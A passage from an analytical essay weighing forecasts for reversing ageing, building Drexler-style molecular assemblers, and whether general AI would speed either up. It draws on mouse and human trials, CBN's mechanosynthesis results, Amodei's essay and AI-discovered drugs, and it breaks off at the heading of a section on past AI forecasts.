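Partial cellular reprogramming has attracted more excitement because it seems to reverse ageing in cells. Four proteins, the Yamanaka factors, can turn an adult cell into one like those of an early embryo. A fully reprogrammed cell would lose its function and might form a tumour, so researchers use the factors briefly or leave one out. The geneticist David Sinclair and his colleagues used reprogramming to restore sight in mice with damaged optic nerves, and *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* says that it has extended the remaining lifespan of aged animals.

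Gains in *remaining* lifespan can sound larger than they are. Doubling the remaining life of a mouse at 90% of its normal lifespan would lengthen its whole life by only 10%. De Grey's milestone, which he calls robust mouse rejuvenation, is much harder to reach. Researchers must take healthy mice from a long-lived strain, begin treatment at two thirds of their normal lifespan, and treble the time they have left. If the strain normally lived for three years, mice treated from the age of two would have to live to five, 67% longer than normal.

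A success on that scale would be hard to explain as the result of curing a single disease that kills mice. It would not show whether the treatments were safe in people, who would have to live with the side effects for decades.

### Human trials

Human studies have so far been small or short, and have mostly measured outcomes other than lifespan. The results below come from a Greek news report, Newsbomb's *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο*.

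| Study or treatment | What researchers measured | Result or status |
|---|---|---|
| CALERIE, a randomised trial of eating less for two years | Three biological indicators of ageing | One slowed by 2–3%, with no significant improvement in the others |
| Stem cells for type 1 diabetes, 2025 | Need for insulin injections | 10 of the 12 patients on the full dose needed none after a year |
| Partial reprogramming of cells in the optic nerve | Mainly safety | Began in 2026 |
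| Metformin and rapamycin | Effects on processes linked to ageing | No proof that either extends life in healthy people |

The diabetes trial had the largest effect, but it concerned one disease, and the patients had to take drugs that suppress the immune system. The reprogramming trial bears more directly on ageing. Life Biosciences, a company that Sinclair co-founded, planned to use a virus to deliver three of the four Yamanaka factors into the eyes of people with glaucoma or another form of optic-nerve damage. It left out the fourth, c-Myc, a gene linked to cancer. A good result would show that doctors can safely rejuvenate some cells in one organ, but it would provide little evidence about the heart, the brain or how long the patients will live.

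CALERIE tested the whole body, but its result is hard to interpret. The indicator that changed was a "clock", which estimates how fast someone is ageing from chemical marks on their DNA. It showed a 2–3% slowdown, but the other two indicators did not confirm this. If the slowdown is real, a person who sustained it for forty years would be biologically about one year younger than their actual age.

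Such measurements, known as biomarkers, could let researchers test treatments without waiting for people to die, but nobody has shown that changing one makes people live longer. Friend reports that people with four organs that are youthful for their age are much less likely to get kidney disease or arthritis, while those with seven are much more likely to get diabetes and Parkinson's disease. A drug could therefore improve several biomarkers and leave the patient worse off. Barzilai (2026), in *Healthy life extension*, endorses Blagosklonny's demand for hard outcomes in mammals instead of "an endless parade of biomarkers".

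The same difficulty affects the largest prize in the field. The XPRIZE Foundation offers up to $81 million for a treatment that, by 2030, makes patients' muscles, brains and immune systems function as if they were twenty years younger. Many of the clinicians Friend interviewed doubted that anyone would manage it. A winning team would have shown a large improvement in function, which would be valuable in itself, but would not yet have shown that patients live longer.

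### What researchers could show by 2037 and 2051

A trial that measures deaths need not take decades if the treatment is powerful enough. In a hypothetical trial of 10,000 men aged 60, each has a 1.2% risk of dying that year, and half receive a treatment that stops their risk from rising. After five years, about 350 of the untreated men and 280 of the treated men would be dead, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Volunteers are usually healthier than average, so a real trial would need more people or more time. A trial of this size would probably not detect the effect of a drug that reduced the risk by only a tenth.

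But five years of lower risk cannot show that the treatment adds twenty years of life. It might stop working after ten years or cause cancer after fifteen. Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* (2024), which is sympathetic to de Grey, predicts that nobody will know a treatment's effect on lifespan until at least ten to twenty years after it arrives.

By 2037, researchers could therefore achieve robust mouse rejuvenation and, with luck, show that a treatment reduces deaths in people over a few years. Showing this in people would require a large trial to begin by about 2031. That leaves little time, since the reprogramming trial that began in 2026 treats a single nerve and mainly tests safety.

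National statistics could test Kurzweil's date sooner than any trial. If whole populations reached escape velocity in 2032, death rates at each age would be about 35% lower by 2037, clearly distinguishable from the fall of about 7% expected if life expectancy rose by two months a year. But if only a few diligent or wealthy people had the treatments, national figures would barely change, and researchers would have to compare those people with others who were equally diligent and wealthy.

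A trial that began in 2031 could have followed people for twenty years by 2051, long enough to confirm a large gain in lifespan. Nobody could have reached 150 by then, because everyone born in 1901 or earlier has already died. Claims about living for 500 or 1,000 years would still be extrapolations.

De Grey's original timetable also suggests that his current dates are too early. In 2004 he put the mouse milestone ten years away and treatments for people at least 25 years away, a gap of at least 15 years. If he achieves the milestone in 2028 and the gap holds, the first treatments would arrive in 2043 or later. Doctors would have at most eight years of results by 2051, and would not know until about 2063 whether their first patients had gained twenty years.

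## Evidence on molecular manufacturing

Nobody has built even a crude prototype of a molecular manufacturing system, whereas researchers can test treatments for ageing on mice. In 2026 a Canadian company bonded 18 carbon atoms to chosen sites on a silicon surface, but the self-copying machine in the best-known proposal would contain up to a billion atoms.

### Drexler's proposal

In his 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories that build smaller factories, down to machines small enough to make products with every atom in its place. K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992).

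Chemists usually choose ingredients that will react in the right way and let the molecules collide at random in a liquid. Drexler proposed a machine, the assembler, that would carry each reactive molecule to its place. It could then pick one site out of many identical ones, and prevent unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart. Making bonds by mechanical positioning is called mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that Drexler did not think assemblers could build everything that could exist.

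One assembler would be far too slow to make anything visible. Placing a million atoms per second, it would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of carbon. Drexler's solution was a machine that copies itself. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he estimated that its parts would total fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. At the same rate, a copy would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

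One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the number would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in the same ten hours. If they were made of carbon, they would weigh 1.4 milligrams in total. Twenty more doublings would take another five and a half hours and bring the total to 1.4 kilograms.

Copying speed matters surprisingly little, and less than accuracy. If copying took ten times as long, the 69 billion machines would be ready in just over four days. If only half of the copies worked, the population would grow by 50% each cycle instead of doubling, and there would be about 2 million machines after ten hours.

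By 2003 Drexler was proposing desktop factories without free-floating replicators. Small machines fixed in place would pass parts to larger ones. Freitas and Merkle quote his calculation that if each stage joins a thousand pieces, ten stages lead from molecules to a car. Small machines would also work quickly, since an arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, completes a million times as many strokes per second. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, expects such a factory to make complex products in hours or days.

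### The argument with Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought assemblers were physically impossible. In a 2001 article he argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might stay bonded to a finger.

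Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler replied that he had never proposed an assembler with a finger for every atom. He argued that an assembler would hold a whole molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, already control reactions without such fingers.

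Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work only in water. He argued that they therefore cannot build anything unstable in water, and that no living thing makes silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. He also asked how an assembler would detect errors and replace damaged enzymes.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring dry molecules together, and computers and spare parts would deal with errors and breakdowns. With suitable ingredients, he expected a million or more reactions per second, as reliable as the switching in a computer. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, so he saw no reason for the factories' products to resemble wood or bone.

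In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and a robot arm controls only a few of the directions in which they can move. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

The finger objection fails against Drexler's actual proposal, and Smalley moved on from it. In his remarks on enzymes, Smalley conceded only that assemblers could work in water, and he thought such machines could never make most modern technology. The Foresight Nanotech Institute took these remarks as a general concession that assemblers could work. The letters did not settle whether dry mechanosynthesis would work, since neither man cited an experiment that had tested it. They did not discuss dates either,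 though Drexler quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible are "probably underestimating how long it will take".

### Two official attempts to assess it

In 2003 Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join up by themselves as they jostle together, could be used in manufacturing. The National Research Council committee also considered Drexler's more ambitious idea and published its conclusions in *A Matter of Size* (2006).

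The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, but not for very complex objects, because it has no way to correct errors. If each part has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 37% of objects with 1,000 parts will be flawless, but fewer than one in 20,000 objects with 10,000 parts will be flawless.

The committee said that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate, efficiency or range of reactions of Drexler's machines. His arguments used accepted science, but experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. Calculating that a structure would be stable also does not show how to build it. The committee compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Sputnik reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison does not favour either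 side.

The report gives one date. If the smallest features that factories could make kept halving every five years, they would reach atomic size in about 40 years, or around 2046. Eight halvings would take them from the 90 nanometres of the time to 0.35 nanometres, roughly the spacing of atoms on a silicon surface. But this projection is for patterning surfaces, and an assembler would also have to build upwards. The committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before they shrank that far, which might remove the reason to keep making features smaller.

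Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) was a more optimistic roadmap, with Drexler as one of its technical leaders. It has three stages, or "horizons":

- *Horizon I* uses existing tools, such as DNA structures, proteins and microscopes that can move atoms.
- *Horizon II* adds artificial molecular machines that work in liquids.
- *Horizon III* has machines that do dry chemistry and make products up to a metre or more across.

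The table of these horizons gives no years. According to the roadmap, experts disagreed strongly about how quickly progress would come. The roadmap's route starts with biological molecules in water, much like the enzyme-based machines Smalley was willing to consider, and later moves out of water.

### Moving and bonding atoms

The basic laboratory instrument is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a sharp tip close to a surface and measures the electric current between them. In a demonstration published in 1990, two IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name by dragging 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface. The atoms bonded only weakly to the metal, and such patterns survive only at very low temperatures.

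Strong bonds are harder to control. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a layer of hydrogen and removed chosen hydrogen atoms with a current from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope. The bare spots remain stable at room temperature, and other atoms can attach there. Australian researchers later used this method to put single phosphorus atoms into silicon. This is lithography with atomic precision, but the phosphorus arrives in a gas whose molecules strike the surface at random angles. Researchers have achieved atomically precise placement in this way for only a few elements, according to *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025).

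Barrera's team works at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which has produced the closest approach yet to Drexler's chemistry. An ordinary microscope tip has an irregular end, so nobody knows exactly which atoms will react. CBN reverses the arrangement:

1. The researchers scatter tool molecules over a silicon surface. Each stands on three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped with iodine.
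2. They hold a silicon chip with a flat tip above the surface. Current through one of the molecules produces an image of the tip, which is the building site.
3. They raise the voltage to knock off the iodine and expose the reactive carbon.
4. They turn the voltage off and push the chip towards the molecule, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper at each attempt. They take a new image after each one.
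5. Once a bond has formed, they pull the chip away. What happens next depends on which bond breaks.

The carbon pair stays on the chip if its bond to the tool breaks, but if the silicon's own bonds break instead, the tool pulls out a silicon atom. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the carbon stayed on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 trials.

To place carbon more reliably, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at CBN then covered the chip with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms at the target, so the carbon had only one suitable place to settle (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). To remove silicon more reliably, Blue and colleagues, also at CBN, shortened the tool's legs and attached its carbon pair to a carbon atom, which binds the pair more strongly than the original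 germanium atom did.

| Operation | Intended result | Largest structure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 (96%) | One atom at a time |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) | A few operations in sequence |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 (93%) | Nine pairs in an X |
| Extend one of two neighbouring pairs to four carbons | 45 of 49 (92%) | One four-carbon chain beside a pair |
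| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 (84%) | Two four-carbon chains |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 (100%) | About ten atoms removed |

These results suggest Smalley's last letter was right about bare silicon, where pushing the molecules together often gave the wrong reaction. But changing the site or the tool mostly solved the problem, as Drexler had said it would, without enzymes or water and with movement in only one direction. Smalley's list of reactions is still short. CBN can remove hydrogen or silicon, and add carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon pairs. Nobody knows for how many other reactions redesign would work as well.

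All the figures in the table come from one company's preprints. Their co-authors include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have long advocated molecular manufacturing. The researchers identified the products from microscope images and computer simulations, which is strong evidence but not confirmation by another laboratory.

### The distance to an assembler

CBN's errors would add up quickly in a larger object. Building two neighbouring four-carbon chains requires four successful transfers, and at the measured rates the chance of completing all four is 70%. All 163 removals succeeded, but that record is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2%. A billion-atom machine would have at least an even chance of containing no misplaced atoms only if the error rate were below about one in 1.4 billion.

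A real machine could tolerate some errors, and its builders could repair others. Blue and colleagues removed stray silicon atoms with the same kind of tool that had dislodged them, and call this a preliminary form of error correction. They would still need far lower error rates to build anything as complicated as a robot arm.

Cowie and colleagues do not give a building speed in their main text, but a method that requires an image after every attempt is bound to be slow. At an illustrative rate of one atom a minute, a billion-atom machine would take 1,900 years to build. Drexler's replicator was supposed to work 60 million times as fast as that.

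CBN's apparatus is also far from copying itself. Chemists make the tool molecules in bulk by ordinary methods and scatter them at random. Each molecule delivers its carbon pair once, and the researchers then move to a fresh one. An assembler would have to reload its tools or make new ones. The carbon experiments took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, though the redesigned tool also removed silicon at 77 kelvin.

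DNA origami avoids some of these difficulties. ASU News' *Hao Yan receives 2020 Foresight Institute Feynman Prize* (2020) explains that a DNA scaffold folds into a planned shape as its chemical letters pair up, and shorter "staple" strands hold it together. Vast numbers of copies form at once. The 2007 roadmap already described frameworks of about a million atoms, and researchers have since built versions with moving arms. But the strands reach their places by random motion, so the committee's warning about uncorrected errors applies. The structures are also made of DNA, not metal or diamond. A DNA arm might one day hold molecules for an assembler, which is roughly what the roadmap's second horizon requires.

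In the mid-1990s, the Foresight Institute created the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize as a test of progress. According to Hal's *Feynman Grand Prize comments* (1996), a winner must build a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and positions objects to within 0.1 nanometres, and a device that adds 8-bit numbers and fits inside a 50-nanometre cube. The rules require 32 copies of each. The institute's *Feynman Prizes* still listed the prize as unclaimed in March 2026. CBN's microscope has the necessary precision, but the silicon pyramid that carries its building site is about 200 micrometres tall, 2,000 times the width allowed for the whole arm.

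### Forecast dates

Few people have given dates for assemblers or medical nanorobots, and several of the dates that exist concern something easier.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2003 | Molecular assembly helps to overcome disease and poverty | By the 2020s | Has not happened |
| British Telecom | 2005 | Nanobots in toothpaste attack plaque | 2026–2045 | Period has just begun |
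| National Research Council | 2006 | Atomic-scale lithography in factories, if the trend continues | About 2046 | Not yet due |
| Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute | 2007 | Atomic precision becomes necessary for Moore's law | Probably by 2022 | Chipmakers still did not place individual atoms |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Nanotechnology helps to join human brains to computers | 2030s | Not yet due |

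The first forecast appears in Kurzweil's *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003). If "by the 2020s" means before the decade began, the forecast has failed. If it means before the decade ends, molecular manufacturing has three years to go from patterns of 18 atoms to products that reduce poverty, which is not plausible. The toothpaste forecast in Elon University's *Forward 150* has until 2045. *Forward 150* does not specify whether the nanobots must be atomically precise, and a looser definition would make the forecast much easier to fulfil.

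Even if a factory could build medical nanorobots in a cold vacuum, they would still have to work in warm, salty blood without falling apart, clumping together or provoking the immune system. CBN's experiments do not address any of these problems.

The atom counts allow a rough check on the dates 2037 and 2051. Going from 18 atoms to a billion takes almost 26 doublings. The number of atoms in the largest structure would have to double about every five months to reach a billion by 2037, or about once a year to reach it by 2051. No record shows growth at either rate. IBM's 35 xenon atoms even outnumber CBN's 18 carbon atoms, although CBN's are much harder to place. The check is also based only on size, and a billion atoms in a simple pattern would not be a machine.

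A sudden change is possible, because a device that could build more devices would remove the limits of working with a single microscope. Tools could also improve quickly if AI-assisted design of molecules replaced some trial and error. But no such device exists yet, and the published experiments do not indicate when one will. An assembler by 2037 would therefore require several breakthroughs in a row. The evidence does not rule one out by 2051, but it gives no good reason to expect one.

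### Why forecasts are scarce and money went elsewhere

Molecular manufacturing has no data series that forecasters can extend, because each landmark experiment used a different material and a different kind of bond. AI forecasters, by contrast, can extend curves for computing power, test scores and task length. The National Research Council reported that most scientists and engineers in nanoscale research thought it too early to predict what molecular manufacturing systems could do. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible or when, if ever, it might be developed. In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2014), the scientist Adam Marblestone said that the technology seemed compatible in principle with the known laws of physics, but this does not indicate when it might arrive.

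Molecular manufacturing also has no large group of specialists to survey, and those who work on it tend to believe in it, as with the AGI researchers of 2012. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, complain that older, speculative papers often dominate the field's literature.

Governments spent heavily on nanotechnology, but mostly on work other than molecular manufacturing. The United States launched its multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001. Its definition of nanotechnology, which the National Research Council reproduces, starts with the size of the things studied, so work on fine powders, coatings and carbon nanotubes qualified even if it did not try to position atoms. A later edition of *Engines of Creation* describes how researchers relabelled existing work as nanotechnology while government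 and industry projected a trillion-dollar market within ten years.

Politics may have widened the gap. Drexler had warned that replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth, and Smalley, a leading campaigner for federal funding, feared such talk would turn the public against the whole field. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision while the industry had much more modest aims, such as stain-resistant trousers.

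Commercial incentives also favoured products such as coatings over assemblers. A company can sell a stronger coating as soon as it can make it by the tonne, whereas an assembler may earn nothing until its tools, arms and controls all work together. The 2007 roadmap acknowledged that industry can seldom afford such long and risky research, and called on governments and philanthropists to pay for it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* says that investment remains relatively small. CBN's work, funded by the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, is an exception.

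## Whether general AI would speed up the other technologies

On present evidence, neither an end to ageing nor an assembler looks likely by 2037. Many forecasters expect both soon after AGI anyway, because they think AGI would do the research. Their argument has three premises:

1. A shortage of skilled thought is the main thing holding research back.
2. AGI will supply skilled thought cheaply and in vast amounts.
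3. The remaining obstacles, such as slow experiments, regulation and a lack of factories, will then give way quickly.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest recent version of the argument. He predicts that "powerful AI" would achieve in five to ten years the biological progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100. He defines this as a system more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. An AGI could be far less capable than that and cost more than a human researcher. Even if AGI arrives in 2037, Amodei's five to ten years might therefore start later.

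He thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He also thinks that more highly talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, because the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing.

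These examples suggest that skilled thought is scarce, but Amodei chose them from among the successes. A fair test would also count the ideas that looked just as promising and failed in the laboratory. If there were many, much of the progress came from experiments that showed which ideas worked.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because he accepts that there are limits to what intelligence can do. He notes that cells and animals grow at their own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and physics constrain everybody. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he gives no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei's essay partly addresses this in a footnote, where he writes that AI will keep improving but the other limits will increasingly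 determine the pace.

Amodei's forecast for ageing is weaker than his general case. He suggests that human lifespan could double to 150, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. Most of that gain came from preventing early deaths. Adding another 75 years by lowering death rates alone would mean cutting them to about one 660th of today's. Treatments would have to slow or reverse ageing itself, which none of those behind the twentieth-century gain did. Amodei acknowledges the difference but trusts the trend to continue. He also concedes that researchers might double lifespan within ten years and not yet know it.

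### What AI has done for drugs

Drug development is a useful test of whether general AI would speed up other technologies, because AI can already do some of the intellectual work while the later steps still require testing in people.

AI has clearly succeeded at predicting the structure of proteins. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, did much better than decades of careful physical modelling, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But knowing a protein's shape is not enough to tell whether blocking it will help a sick person. Michael Levitt, another Nobel laureate in chemistry, makes this point in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), saying that scientists have good computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins, but not of patients.

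Rentosertib is probably the best example of an AI-designed drug. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, puts the usual time at three to four years. That is a saving of up to two and a half years in a process that can last 15, the figure in Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

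| Drug and disease | Trial | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Phase 2a, 12 weeks | 71 | Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 ml on 60 mg once a day |
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Phase 3, 52 weeks | 320 planned | Due to finish at the end of 2029 |
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Phase 3, results at 16 weeks | 693 | Skin clear or almost clear in 71%, against 11% on placebo and 32% on an older drug |
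| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Phase 3, results at 16 weeks | 1,108 | 69%, against 13% and 30% |

The gain of 98 ml reported in Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) is an average over only 18 people, according to *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Insilico Medicine also reports that the drug lowered patients' biological age on six ageing clocks. But the patients had an age-related disease, so the clocks may have registered an improvement in the disease rather than slower ageing in general.

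The zasocitinib results, from the drug company Takeda, are much firmer, but they provide less evidence about AI. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that people dispute whether the drug counts as AI-discovered. Zasocitinib acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, an approved drug that it beat in a separate trial, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Its developers found a better molecule for a target that others had already proved. American regulators are expected to decide on zasocitinib in early 2027, and as of October 2026 they had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug.

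The overall record has the same pattern. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites a count by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1 trials but only 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2, about the usual rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, which is mainly what phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on understanding the disease.

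Ten drugs are too few to settle this, because four successes would be plausible with any true success rate between about 12% and 74%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer phase 2 success rate of 45% for AI-based companies, against 29% for the industry, also from limited data. But Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate in trials, even though he has a commercial interest in saying they had.

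So far, AI has shortened the early thinking but not most of the later waiting. Amodei could fairly reply that these tools are narrow. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that runs whole research programmes, chooses targets and invents new methods of measurement. No drug trial has yet tested such a system.

### Steps that have to wait

Adding researchers, human or artificial, cannot speed up experiments that must be done one after another because each depends on the last. Ten rounds of cell culture at three weeks each take seven months, and ten mouse lifespan experiments take 20 to 30 years. A million copies of an AGI could run thousands of such sequences at the same time, and might need fewer rounds because they chose better experiments, but each lifespan experiment would still take as long as the mice took to age.

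Trials in people are slower still. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer trials. Amodei replies that trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work, and that a very effective one could get through in about a year. The statistics partly support him. If a drug's effect were as large as zasocitinib's, about 15 patients in each group would usually be enough to show that it beats a placebo. Takeda enrolled about 1,800 across its two trials, which also compared the drug with a rival and monitored side effects. A company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. If the side effect is a cancer that takes ten years to develop, the company must also wait ten years. Regulators would probably insist on such evidence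 for a treatment that healthy people might take for life.

Another reply is that computer models could replace some trials. BioinvestGPT, a Danish company, simulates trials on virtual patients, and KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that the company correctly predicted five of six recent results. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time. Such models could save years by weeding out bad candidates, but a model of ageing would have no successful human treatment to learn from.

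Amodei puts most hope in biomarkers, which would let researchers see within months whether a treatment slowed ageing. Researchers would first have to show that changing the biomarker makes people live longer, which requires the long trial that biomarkers are supposed to replace. They could shorten that trial by recruiting very old people. The yearly risk of death at 90 is about 13 times what it is at 60, so a difference in deaths would appear much sooner. However, a treatment that works at 60 might come too late at 90.

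Production may add further delay. A factory can make billions of pills, but some cell therapies require technicians to remove each patient's cells, alter them and put them back. If clinics could treat a million people in the first year and doubled their capacity every year, they would need ten years to treat a billion people.

In molecular manufacturing, an experimenter can see within minutes whether an atom has bonded in the right position, and no regulator has to approve the attempt. The later stages could also be quick, because a working assembler could help build more. AGI might therefore speed up this field more than it speeds up ageing research, but it could not produce a practical assembler if the necessary reactions do not work.

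### From AGI in 2037 to a treatment in use

The table follows an anti-ageing treatment from the arrival of AGI at the start of 2037 to its use in ordinary clinics. Times are in years.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Testing it in old mice | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Human trials and approval | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Production and wide use | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Year in use | 2041 | 2055 | 2072 |

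The fast column combines rentosertib's 18 months with Amodei's one-year trial. The middle column uses the low end of Amodei's five to ten years for discovery, then adds two years for early trials, five for a trial that counts deaths and one for approval. The slow column uses the high end of his range and the average length of cancer trials, and assumes a therapy that technicians must prepare for each patient. The production times are guesses.

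Thinking takes up at most five of the 18 years in the middle column. Even if AGI found the candidate instantly, the treatment would not be in use until 2050. A forecast of the early 2040s therefore depends more on assumptions about trials than on how intelligent the AI is.

All three columns also assume that the first candidate works. KSL reports that regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates. Testing 20 at once would give a 92% chance of at least one success if their outcomes were independent, but 20 treatments based on the same mistaken theory of ageing would probably all fail. If the first candidate failed, starting again from the mice would move the middle date to 2066. Even then, a single treatment would not bring escape velocity.

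### One assumption behind several dates

A chain of estimates like this is more uncertain than any single step in it. Suppose a forecaster's date for AGI is typically wrong by eight years, and her estimate of the delay between AGI and the treatment is typically wrong by six. If the two errors are unrelated, her date for the treatment is typically wrong by √(8² + 6²), or ten years. If the same things cause both errors, such as a war that delays both AI and medical research, the typical error could be as much as 14 years.

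The argument also holds only if several things are all true. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2037, and each of the three premises a 70% chance assuming the earlier ones hold, should give only a 17% chance to all of them being true (0.5 × 0.7³). Their overall probability of a treatment could be higher, because ageing research might still succeed in some other way.

Forecasts that share an assumption cannot confirm one another. If AGI, an end to ageing, molecular nanotechnology and the singularity each had a 50% chance of happening by 2051, and the four were independent, there would be only a 6% chance that none of them happened by then. If AGI were both necessary and sufficient for the other three, that chance would be 50%. Four dates close together would then come from one forecast of AGI and three guesses about how long its consequences would take, so their closeness would not show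 that four separate lines of evidence agree.

Kurzweil's dates are linked because he expects computing to drive all four developments. If AI takes ten years longer than he thinks, his dates for medicine and nanotechnology lose much of their basis too. De Grey's dates are more independent because he based them on a theory of how to repair the body that doesn't require AGI. However, his own milestone in mice is so far behind schedule that his dates are not useful corroboration.

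Progress does not depend entirely on AGI, because narrower AI is also useful. Insilico used narrower AI to design rentosertib, and better tools of that kind could lead to treatments sooner even if AGI never arrives.

### Could the other technologies come first?

Earlier forecasters often expected the other technologies to come before AGI. Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer the brain relied on microscopic robots scanning it from inside the blood vessels. On that view, nanotechnology and neuroscience would have to advance a long way before AGI, and a delay in either would delay AGI too. Molecular manufacturing might also have sped up AGI by making computers far cheaper.

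Neither seems likely now. AI has advanced rapidly even though nobody has scanned a human brain in enough detail to copy it, and atomic assembly has barely begun. Amodei thinks copying a human mind into software is almost certainly possible in principle, but he expects it to take more than five to ten years even with powerful AI. He also points out that AI research now contributes to neuroscience. For example, researchers found a computational mechanism in artificial networks that others later found in the brains of mice.

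The old order, in which AGI arrives only after much of the early work in neuroscience and nanotechnology is done, could return if present methods stopped improving well short of AGI. Copying the brain would then be one of the few remaining routes, and the date of AGI would depend on progress in scanning. Forecasters could no longer count on AGI to speed up that early work.

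## Studies of how past AI forecasts turned out

Anyone who expects general AI to speed up medicine or manufacturing needs to estimate when it will arrive. For decades, starting in the 1950s, forecasters set that date too early. More recently, they have often set dates too late for narrower achievements, such as winning a gold medal in mathematics.

### Ninety-five dates

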